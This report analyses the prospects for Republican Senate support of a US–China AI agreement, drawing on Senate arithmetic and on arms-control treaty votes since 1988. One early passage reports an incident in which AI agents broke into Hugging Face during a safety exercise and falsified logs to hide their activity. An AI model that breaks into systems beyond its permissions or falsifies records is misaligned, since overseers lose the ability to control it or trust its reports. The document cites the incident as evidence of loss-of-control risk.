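# Prospects for Republican support of a US–China AI agreement framed as national security

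## What an agreement could contain and how many Republican votes it would need

An agreement between the United States and China on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would commit the two governments to limit what the most capable AI systems do, or at least to warn each other when one goes wrong. The two countries build the world's most advanced systems, and each regards AI as critical to competing with the other. By late November 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on the principle that people should make major military decisions, but neither understanding limits how companies build AI.

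The prospects for a more ambitious agreement, and for its survival, depend heavily on the Republican Party. A Republican president negotiates for the United States until January 2029, and 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. In 1988 and the decade after, most Republican senators voted for arms control treaties that bound Moscow. Republican senators today might do the same for an agreement with Beijing if it included verification (means for each side to check that the other complies) and reciprocity (the same kind of limits and inspections for both), and if its sponsors presented it as a gain for American security. A telephone line and a cap on the size of AI models need very different numbers of votes, so this section first describes what an agreement could contain.

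### Frontier models and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models by using computers to adjust their weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behavior. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. It roughly indicates how capable a model will be, and it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are easier for inspectors to find than research ideas. Many proposals to limit frontier AI therefore start from compute. The finished weights are a file, however, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

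Governments worry about misuse of such models and about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calling the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

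Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. When American officials mention an "SI dialogue", they mean talks about AI.

### Four possible agreements

The least demanding agreement is a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in September, the White House announced such a channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the administration chose to lead the talks, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

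A working channel would require both countries to set up incident reporting, but it would not limit what either could build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

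Joint measures to keep dangerous models from terrorists would be more demanding. At a G20 finance meeting in August, Bessent previewed guardrails against the spread of powerful models to non-state actors, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Such measures could include protecting weights from theft, testing models for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and holding back models that fail the tests. Holding back models would burden China in particular, because its companies publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download and Beijing has made that openness central to its AI strategy. American officials have already delayed or restricted some releases by Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, so a Republican senator could see a reciprocal rule as a concession by Beijing. But China's state broadcaster,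 in a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms, demanded that Washington first prove that its rules bind its own companies.

An agreement could also require that people decide on the use of military and nuclear force. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). A rule written for nuclear weapons would be narrower than his phrase "major military actions" and leave less room for dispute about what counts as major. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out. It currently requires little of either side, but adding inspections would open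 their armed forces to outside scrutiny.

Verified limits on training frontier models would be by far the most demanding agreement. So far they exist only as drafts by researchers and campaigners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several, including a treaty by Miotti and Wasil that would cap training compute globally, and notes that other authors would rather coordinate existing institutions than found a new one. The strict version drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would involve an executive council, a director-general, and technical divisions to track chips, verify how they are used and control certain research. The paper also identifies Taiwan as a complication, since most of the world's AI chips come from there and its diplomatic position is delicate.

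Specialists who favor talks doubt that governments are near such a step. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment judged that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible for now. His paper *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) proposed instead that each country work on safety separately and share some of what it learns. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Both men were judging what Washington and Beijing would sign, and Senate approval is a separate obstacle.

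### The legal forms

American law offers four main ways to make such a promise, described in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report.

A treaty needs the advice and consent of two thirds of the senators present. The Senate can attach conditions to its resolution of ratification, and the president must accept them to ratify the treaty. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, needs ordinary legislation from the House and the Senate, either before or after the president negotiates it. A sole executive agreement is also binding, but the president makes it on his own constitutional authority, without a vote in Congress. A political commitment has no legal force and needs no vote either. Mulligan cites an estimate that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 percent of US international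 agreements.

A political commitment is enough for an incident channel or a bare pledge on human control of force, though a president could try to make the pledge binding through a sole executive agreement, relying on his powers as commander in chief. Measures against terrorists could begin the same way where existing law already lets officials act. For example, the administration has used export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to hold back Anthropic models. New duties for companies, such as a ban on publishing certain model weights, would probably require a statute, which a congressional-executive agreement would supply.

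Limits on training are poorly suited to an agreement that bypasses Congress. A political commitment does not change domestic law, so it would give the president no new power to order a private company to stop a training run or admit foreign inspectors to a data center. The State Department's criteria for choosing the form of an agreement include the risk to the nation as a whole, the need for further legislation, past practice and the preference of Congress. For training limits, at least the first two favor a treaty or a statute.

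An existing law could also forbid the president to act alone. Section 2573 of title 22 of the United States Code, which survives from the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, bars any action under that act "or any other Act" that would oblige the country to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or further legislation by Congress, according to the text on GovInfo. Even if the provision covers AI, supporters could choose between a treaty, which needs two thirds of the Senate, and an ordinary bill.

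It is unclear whether AI falls under the provision, which does not define armaments. A frontier model doesn't closely resemble one, since a private company owns it and most customers use it for office work or programming. Yet the same model may find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and a cap on training would limit the military's future tools along with everyone else's. A rule that people must authorize strikes might fall outside the provision for another reason, because it restricts how the armed forces fight rather than their size or equipment. A political commitment arguably does not "obligate" the United States, and a president who relied on his constitutional powers could argue that he was not acting under any act of Congress.

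The national security framing makes an AI agreement harder for its advocates to secure, because describing it as arms control strengthens the case that it limits armaments and that the president lacks the authority to conclude it alone.

Some senators would want to insist on a treaty. When the Senate approved the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. But in 1972 Congress used ordinary legislation to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement, the first agreement with Moscow to limit strategic offensive weapons, although it was a five-year stopgap. In 1996 the Justice Department advised that Congress may pass a law authorizing the president to change American obligations under an earlier treaty, including an arms control treaty.

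Legal scholars also disagree about when an agreement must be a treaty. John Yoo has argued that the Constitution requires one for subjects outside Congress's listed powers, including arms control, while Louis Henkin considered the congressional-executive agreement a complete alternative (both cited in Mulligan). Yoo does not require a treaty for international commerce, which Congress may regulate, so under his test Congress might be able to approve a cap on commercial training as a bill. The courts are unlikely to settle the matter. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sued over its form, a federal appeals court held that the question belonged to the political branches.

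### The arithmetic in the new Senate

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Their ninth Senate gain came in Alaska, the last race to be decided, and brought their caucus to 56 seats (Altimari and Lesniewski, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, 2026). Republicans will hold the other 44 (CBS News, *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026), down from 53 in the outgoing Senate. The new Senate sits from January 3, 2027.

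A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. A bill needs only a simple majority to pass, but opponents can filibuster it by refusing to end debate, and ending debate usually takes 60 votes. The number of Republican votes needed is the total required minus the number of Democratic votes in favor.

| Senate | Democratic votes in favor | Republicans needed for a treaty | Republicans needed to end a filibuster |
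|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing (53 Republicans, 47 Democrats) | 47 | 20 of 53 | 13 of 53 |
| From January 3, 2027 (44 Republicans, 56 Democrats) | 56 | 11 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| From January 3, 2027, with five Democrats opposed | 51 | 16 of 44 | 9 of 44 |

If every Democrat votes for a treaty, its supporters now need a quarter of Senate Republicans, down from 38 percent before the election. If five Democrats defected, they would need 16 of the 44 Republicans, or 36 percent, which would erase most of that gain. Some Democrats could plausibly defect because they find the agreement too weak, distrust Beijing as much as any Republican does, or don't want to give Trump a diplomatic success.

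The remaining Republicans may also be harder to persuade than the average member of the old caucus. Democrats took seats in Maine, Alaska, North Carolina and Ohio, as well as in more conservative states such as Mississippi. If the Republicans who held those seats were more willing than their colleagues to vote with Democrats, the gain is smaller than it appears.

The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If six Republicans who disliked a treaty but did not want to defeat it stayed away, 63 of the remaining 94 senators could approve it, and it would need seven Republican votes instead of 11. Absences do not lower the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster on a bill, because that threshold is three fifths of the whole Senate.

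A bill must also pass the House, where the new Democratic majority could supply the votes if it stayed united. A congressional-executive agreement is therefore the easier route to a binding commitment, since it would need four Republican votes in the Senate and none in the House. However, the Senate tends to insist that arms control agreements go through the treaty process, so some senators might vote no because of the form even if they accepted the substance.

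A treaty that limited training might still need a separate law after 67 senators voted for it. Many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and in 1998 Congress passed the act that made its prohibitions enforceable against private persons. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would need 11 Republican votes for consent and then at least four for the bill, with conditions to bargain over each time.

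Only the president can negotiate for the United States, and the Senate can vote on a treaty only after he submits it. Democrats therefore cannot start any kind of agreement without Trump before January 2029.

### Commitments that need no vote

Trump could agree to an incident channel or a pledge on human control without a vote in Congress. Republican senators' support would still matter to whether either one lasts. A president who can make a political commitment or a sole executive agreement alone can also end it alone, as Mulligan explains, and so can his successor. Trump did this in 2018, when he left the nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration had made as a political commitment.

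If Republican senators have loudly opposed the agreement, a Republican president taking office in 2029 would be tempted to drop it. Beijing can see this, so it has less reason to give up anything of value for an American promise that may expire that year. Even before then, a commitment may need Congress to provide money or pass the law requiring companies to report incidents, and that law would have to overcome a filibuster.

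Senate approval only partly protects a treaty from withdrawal by a president. The Constitution has no provision for leaving a treaty, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can write withdrawal terms into the statute, as it did when it authorized World Health Organization membership and provided for a year's notice before withdrawal. A similar clause for an AI agreement would give supporters a reason to seek four Republican votes even where the president could act without them.

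## The historical record: Republican votes on arms control since 1988

Between 1988 and 2010 the Senate voted on seven prominent arms control treaties, five with Moscow on nuclear forces and two open to every country. Five of them had majority Republican support. The earliest, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, is the closest precedent for a verified agreement with Beijing. A conservative president negotiated it with a government his party distrusted, it let foreign inspectors into both countries, and only four Republican senators voted against it.

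### The missiles behind the INF Treaty

In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older intermediate-range missiles with the SS-20, which carried three warheads instead of one, could be moved and hidden, and could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision, described in a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website. Washington would negotiate for the lowest possible number of such missiles on both sides, while the alliance prepared to station 572 American missiles (464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles) in Western Europe from December 1983.

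In November 1981 President Reagan offered to give up the planned U.S. missiles if Moscow scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles. The Soviet side wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft, with British and French forces counting toward the Western total. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, and the United States kept deploying missiles through 1984, a year without INF talks.

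Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the two sides agreed to equal global ceilings of 100 warheads, and the Soviets agreed in principle to intrusive inspections. In February 1987, Moscow stopped tying an INF agreement to a wider deal, and in July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the whole class of missiles worldwide. He and Reagan signed the treaty on December 8, 1987.

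The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The White House had promoted these "asymmetric reductions favoring the United States" when it sent the treaty to the Senate (Reagan Library, 1988). The missiles carried only about 4 percent of the two countries' nuclear warheads, so each side could still destroy the other.

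Republicans have often credited the deployments with getting Moscow to agree. The timing fits, since the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only after the United States had some of its own to trade. But Biden and Ritch, in *The Treaty Power*, wrote that Reagan's officials had originally considered the 1981 offer "non-negotiable" and that Gorbachev surprised everyone by accepting it. Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, took part in the disputes over Reagan's arms policy, but the timing supports his account too, because most of the concessions came after Gorbachev took power. American strength may have been necessary for the agreement but not sufficient.

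### Inspectors at the factory gates

One of the treaty's hardest verification problems was distinguishing the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not cover. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. Inspectors had to tell apart second stages hidden from view that differed in length by only 20 centimeters, at 2.87 meters for the SS-20 and 3.07 meters for the SS-25.

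According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk around the clock for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the plant's perimeter but not enter the plant. They could also weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and scan the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and look inside.

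The United States had no factory that raised the same problem, but it accepted inspections at one of its own plants for the sake of reciprocity. It chose the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. On July 2, 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, where they could stop, measure and weigh large vehicles leaving the plant. The arrangement lasted until May 31, 2001, according to DTRA, the Defense Department's threat reduction agency, so an American company had foreign inspectors at its gate for almost 13 years. But their task was simpler than checking a data center, because they were looking for heavy objects of known size.

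Other teams checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and made visits at short notice. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, then 15 and later 10. The visits covered only sites the other side had declared, so inspectors could miss a secret depot.

Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's leading opponent, used this gap to argue against immediate ratification. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed, and he argued that the Soviets could have hidden hundreds. He proposed an amendment to delay ratification until the president certified that the Soviet figures were accurate. The Senate set it aside by 81 votes to 13, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*. Most senators were therefore willing to accept strict verification with a known gap.

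### The conservative attack on Reagan

The opposition was loudest outside the Senate. Days before the signing, Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, called Reagan "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". He and the fundraiser Richard Viguerie announced an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance" that began with about 25 activists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. *National Review* devoted an issue to what it called "Reagan's Suicide Pact".

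On January 25, 1988, the day Reagan submitted the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to the Senate, the Conservative Caucus ran a newspaper advertisement comparing him to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. *The Conservative Caucus in 1988* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, reproduces the advertisement.

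The critics also made substantive arguments. *INF Arms Control*, a speech published by the Heritage Foundation, accused Moscow of cheating on five earlier agreements. The accusation was correct for at least one of them, since the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that its radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander and Reagan's first secretary of state, feared that removing the missiles would expose Western Europe to the larger Soviet conventional forces.

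Haig was also running for president. Of the six Republican candidates, only Vice President George H. W. Bush fully supported the treaty, according to *Time*'s *An Offer They Can Refuse*. Four opposed it, and Bob Dole, the party's leader in the Senate, would not commit himself. Yet a national poll found that 63 percent of Republicans favored the treaty, and another poll found that 77 percent of likely Republican voters in Iowa and 74 percent in New Hampshire supported it. According to *Time*, long-shot candidates opposed the treaty because they could not stay in the race without the party's most conservative voters.

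Reagan told television interviewers that his critics did not know what was in the treaty, especially on verification, and that some of them had come to accept war as inevitable. At a White House meeting, Dole objected to these remarks, but he later helped bring the treaty to a vote and voted for it.

Republican senators had their own reasons to support the president. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), the negotiators cultivated a core group of senators during the talks, and Republicans wanted a successful treaty in an election year to demonstrate "peace through strength", the claim that Reagan's military spending had worked. Republican senators could therefore vote for arms control without repudiating the buildup.

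### The Senate's conditions and the vote

The Senate spent four months on the INF Treaty. Reagan's officials testified at more than 70 hearings, answered over 1,300 written questions and handed over 31 volumes of negotiating records, according to his message to the Senate (Reagan Library, 1988). The scrutiny found flaws, and Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva to settle questions from the Armed Services and Intelligence committees. The Senate then made the president obtain Soviet agreement that the resulting documents had the same force as the treaty.

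Opponents tried ten times to change the treaty's text and lost each time. The Senate voted 89 to 8 against an amendment that would have suspended the treaty until the Soviet Union complied with SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty that the Senate never approved. Any change to the text would have required new negotiations with the Soviet Union, so a senator could use an amendment to kill the treaty while claiming to improve it.

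Conditions in the resolution of ratification were less dangerous to the treaty, but one of them caused the longest fight. In 1985 the Reagan administration had announced a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would permit tests of space-based missile defenses. Democrats responded with a condition requiring presidents to interpret the INF Treaty as the Senate had understood it when it consented. A compromise version passed by 72 to 27 with the votes of 20 Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*. The other 26 Republicans voted no, but at least 22 of them voted for the treaty the next day. Reagan later wrote that no such condition could reduce a president's constitutional powers.

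The final vote, on May 27, 1988, was 93 to 5. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* lists the opponents as Republicans Helms, Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire, Steve Symms of Idaho and Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, and Democrat Ernest Hollings of South Carolina. The two absent senators were Democrats, so Republicans voted 42 to 4 in favor.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Nine years later Republicans divided almost evenly over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had much broader inspections. The treaty bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and opens private chemical plants as well as military sites to international inspectors. Bush signed it in January 1993, a week before he left office, so President Bill Clinton had to win the Senate's consent.

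Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee when Republicans took control of the Senate in 1995. He argued that inspectors could not reliably detect secret production of chemical weapons and that the governments most likely to use them would refuse to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also objected that inspections would expose American companies' trade secrets and that the treaty's provisions on sharing chemical technology would help hostile states.

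The Clinton administration expected the Senate to vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1996. Bob Dole, by then the Republican presidential candidate, wrote to the new Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, that a treaty should be effectively verifiable and genuinely global. Republican support weakened, and the administration asked for a postponement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States, which gave its supporters a deadline. They also had the chemical industry's backing. The convention restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a letter read into the Congressional Record, published on GovInfo, warned that American companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales. AI companies might not support an agreement with China in the same way, because a cap on training would limit what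 they could sell, and they would lose nothing if the United States stayed out unless the agreement included similar trade penalties.

The military argument was easier to make because the United States had decided in the 1980s to destroy its chemical weapons, which it no longer considered useful. A senator supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention told colleagues that it would require other countries to do what America was already doing, and quoted an endorsement by General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

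Helms let the treaty out of his committee as part of a wider bargain in which the administration agreed to merge the government's independent arms control agency into the State Department, as he had long wanted. The Senate also voted first on a Republican bill that set penalties for using or acquiring chemical weapons but did not commit the United States to the convention. This vote let Republicans go on record against chemical weapons and still oppose the treaty. The bill passed 53 to 44, as Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 45* shows.

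Negotiations among the White House, Democrats and Republicans then produced 28 agreed conditions, which Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* summarizes. Many answered Helms's objections about sovereignty and business secrets:

- Inspectors needed a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection (one requested by another country on suspicion of cheating) if the owner refused entry, and an administrative warrant for a routine one.
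- No sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an inspector leaked an American company's secrets and kept immunity from a lawsuit, Washington would withhold half its annual contribution to the inspecting organization.
- The president had to certify procedures to protect American intelligence before sharing any of it with that organization.
- The Senate would vote on any later amendment to the convention.

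Helms wanted five more conditions. Among other things, they would have delayed ratification until Russia and several states suspected of having chemical weapons had joined, and barred inspectors of certain nationalities. The Senate removed all five.

Dole changed his position on April 23, the day before the vote. He appeared with Clinton at the White House and said the agreed conditions had answered his concerns. Lott voted yes after Clinton promised in a letter to be prepared to withdraw if other members used the convention to spread chemical weapons technology. The final vote was 74 to 26. Every Democrat voted in favor, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51* puts the Republican split at 29 to 26.

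With 45 Democrats in favor, the treaty needed 22 Republican votes and got 29. The conditions and Lott's support probably secured its passage, although no one can say how many senators would have voted no without them. The United States and China both ratified the convention on April 25, 1997. They are therefore already parties to a treaty that allows international inspectors into private factories, although nearly every other country is too.

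### Seven votes compared

The table covers these two treaties and five others. Four of the five, START I, START II, the Moscow Treaty and New START, reduced or limited long-range nuclear weapons. The fifth, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, would have banned all nuclear explosions. The vote totals for START I and the Moscow Treaty come from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) and *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003). The party splits for START I, START II and the test ban come from counting the names on the roll calls.

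| Treaty and year of vote | President who signed it | President at the vote | Senate majority | Verification | Vote | Republicans, yes–no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988 | Reagan (R) | Reagan (R) | Democratic | Strong: on-site inspections and resident monitors | 93–5 | 42–4 |
| START I, 1992 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Democratic | Strong: on-site inspections, data exchange, missile test data | 93–6 | 38–5 |
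| START II, 1996 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | Republican | Strong: START I's system with additions | 87–4 | 42–4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Clinton (D) | Republican | Broad inspections, but small programs are hard to find | 74–26 | 29–26 |
| Test Ban, 1999 | Clinton (D) | Clinton (D) | Republican | Global sensor network, on-site inspections on request | 48–51 (rejected) | 4–50 |
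| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | G. W. Bush (R) | G. W. Bush (R) | Republican | None of its own | 95–0 | All who voted |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (D) | Obama (D) | Democratic | Strong: up to 18 inspections a year, data exchange | 71–26 | 13–26 |

The test ban's four Republican supporters were John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Its 51 opponents included Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who had left the Republican Party that summer and rejoined it soon afterward.

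### Whether verification won the votes

Republican votes on arms control suggest that verification was not what mattered most to them. The Moscow Treaty required each country to cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012 but provided no inspections to check the result, and no Republican voted against it. Most Republicans rejected the test ban and New START, which had far more verification.

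The Moscow Treaty is weaker evidence against verification than it appears. START I inspectors kept visiting Russian missile bases until 2009. The treaty also required very little. Democrats complained that each side could store its warheads instead of destroying them, Fox News (2015) reported. Biden argued in the debate that Bush intended to make the cuts anyway and that the treaty hardly bound him, according to Vote Smart's *Moscow Treaty*. A Russian violation would have done the United States little harm, so senators had less reason to demand inspections. A cap on training frontier models would carry much higher stakes, because a secret violation could give China a lead in the technology the agreement restrained.

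Many Republicans objected to the test ban because they doubted that sensors could detect very small explosions. They also objected to giving up tests forever, because the United States might someday need one to check its aging weapons. Better sensors would have answered only the first objection. The Senate also rushed the vote, holding it about two weeks after Republican leaders offered a date, even though 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay.

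Turnover in the Senate does not explain the result. Of the Republicans who voted for START I in 1992, 22 were still in the Senate and in the party in 1999, and 19 of them voted against the test ban. One of the 19 was Richard Lugar of Indiana, who had helped defeat hostile amendments to the INF Treaty. He voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention under Clinton and for New START under Obama, so the president's party alone cannot explain his votes.

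The party of the president who signed each treaty matches the votes in the table better than verification does. Most Republicans supported each of the five treaties signed by Republican presidents and opposed both signed by Democrats. START II is an especially useful case because a Republican president signed it but Clinton was in office when it reached the floor. Dole could still present it as a Republican achievement, and he pointed out in his press release, *Senate Gives Approval to START II Treaty with Conditions* (Dole 1996), that Bush had negotiated it. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 18 to 0, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed it.

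That pattern has at least one exception outside the table. In 1997 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to approve the "Flank Document", a revision of the limits on conventional forces in Europe negotiated under Clinton, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67*. The document adjusted an existing treaty and attracted little public attention. Republicans could evidently support a Democratic president's agreement when the stakes were modest.

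New START is harder to interpret because Republicans did ask for more verification. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 285* shows that they voted 33 to 8 for an amendment to increase the number of inspections, which Democrats defeated. Some probably wanted the inspections, but others may have wanted an amendment that Russia would have to accept, which could have stopped the treaty from taking effect. At least four of the 33 later supported the treaty without the change, so the existing inspections were enough for them. Obama had also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, yet only a third of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty.

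Seven votes that differ in so many ways are too few to measure how much each factor mattered. Most Republicans voted against New START even though it included inspections, while the Moscow Treaty won Republican votes without any of its own. The table can't show how Republicans would have voted on a test ban submitted by Reagan or on New START submitted by a President McCain. The parties were also moving further apart by the later votes, which may partly explain the Democratic presidents' poor results. Presidents also choose which treaties to submit, and those that looked hopeless often never reached a vote. No new nuclear arms treaty has reached the Senate floor since 2010, so Senate Republicans have not voted on one since Trump became the party's leader.

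The old rates of support still help in judging whether an AI treaty could win the 11 Republican votes it will need in the new Senate, or 16 if five Democrats defect.

| If Republicans supported an AI treaty at the same rate as | Republican votes out of 44 | Enough with all 56 Democrats? | Enough with five Democrats opposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
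| New START, 2010 | 15 | Yes | No |
| Test Ban, 1999 | 3 | No | No |

The Senate could therefore approve an AI treaty with far less Republican support than in 1988. If Democrats stayed united, the level Obama got for New START would be enough.

### Withdrawals and the end of New START

Republican presidents have since taken the United States out of three arms control treaties, all signed by earlier Republican presidents. The Senate did not vote on any of the withdrawals.

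George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that he would leave the ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon had signed, so that he could build defenses against missiles from countries such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which Republicans had approved by 42 to 4. START II never entered into force and produced none of its planned cuts.

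The United States first accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014, over a new ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect in August 2019. The treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001 after 13 years, so American intelligence agencies had to find the missile without them. A Republican skeptic could fairly ask whether inspections in an AI agreement would last as long as its limits.

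Trump also complained that China, which had never joined the INF Treaty, was free to build the missiles that the United States had given up. An AI agreement with Beijing would remove that objection but not the one about cheating, for which opponents could now cite Russia's violation as an example.

In November 2020 Trump withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. His administration said Russia had restricted flights over parts of its territory. The treaty was meant mainly to make military activity visible, so a dispute over access directly undermined that purpose.

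President Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

These endings complicate the case for a Republican sponsor. A Republican president's signature helped win votes in the Senate, but it did not stop later Republican presidents from leaving the treaties. Beijing would have reason to ask for more than a signature, such as early benefits or limits that would be hard for the United States to abandon.

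### Conditions present when Republicans voted yes

Six conditions recur in the five treaties that most Republicans supported, though not every treaty met all of them.

1. A Republican president had signed the treaty. This was true of all five, including the two that reached a vote under Clinton. An agreement signed by Trump would meet the condition even if the Senate voted after he left office.

2. The United States bargained from strength. It had missiles in Europe before Moscow accepted the INF Treaty, and when it negotiated START II and the Moscow Treaty, Russia was struggling to pay for its existing forces. In the chemical weapons case, Washington was giving up weapons that it no longer wanted.

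3. Inspectors could check compliance on site. Four of the five treaties provided for this. The Moscow Treaty did not, but it demanded little and START I's inspections were still running.

4. The terms were equal or favored the United States. The INF Treaty required Moscow to destroy more than twice as many missiles, and START II would have eliminated Russia's largest multiple-warhead missiles. With New START, by contrast, Republicans voted 35 to 6 for an amendment on Russia's advantage in short-range nuclear weapons, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 287*, and Democrats rejected it.

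5. The treaty left the United States free to keep building defenses. The INF Treaty did not touch Reagan's missile defense program. Dole said in 1996 that missile defense remained his top priority and that approving START II did not tie the Senate's hands on the ABM Treaty. A cap on training could be harder to reconcile with this condition, because the same frontier models may be useful for both cyberattack and cyberdefense.

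6. The Senate attached conditions of its own. START II came with six conditions and seven declarations, none of which required Russia's agreement, according to GovInfo. The 28 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention went further and gave Dole a public reason to change his mind.

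## What the Trump administration has said and done

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has refused to join any global system of rules for AI and promised that American companies will not slow down. It has also opened talks with Beijing about shared dangers and reached a few understandings, none of which is legally binding or includes verification. A Republican senator could cite the president's statements to justify voting for or against an agreement with China.

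### Paris and the United Nations, 2025

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech abroad on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed.

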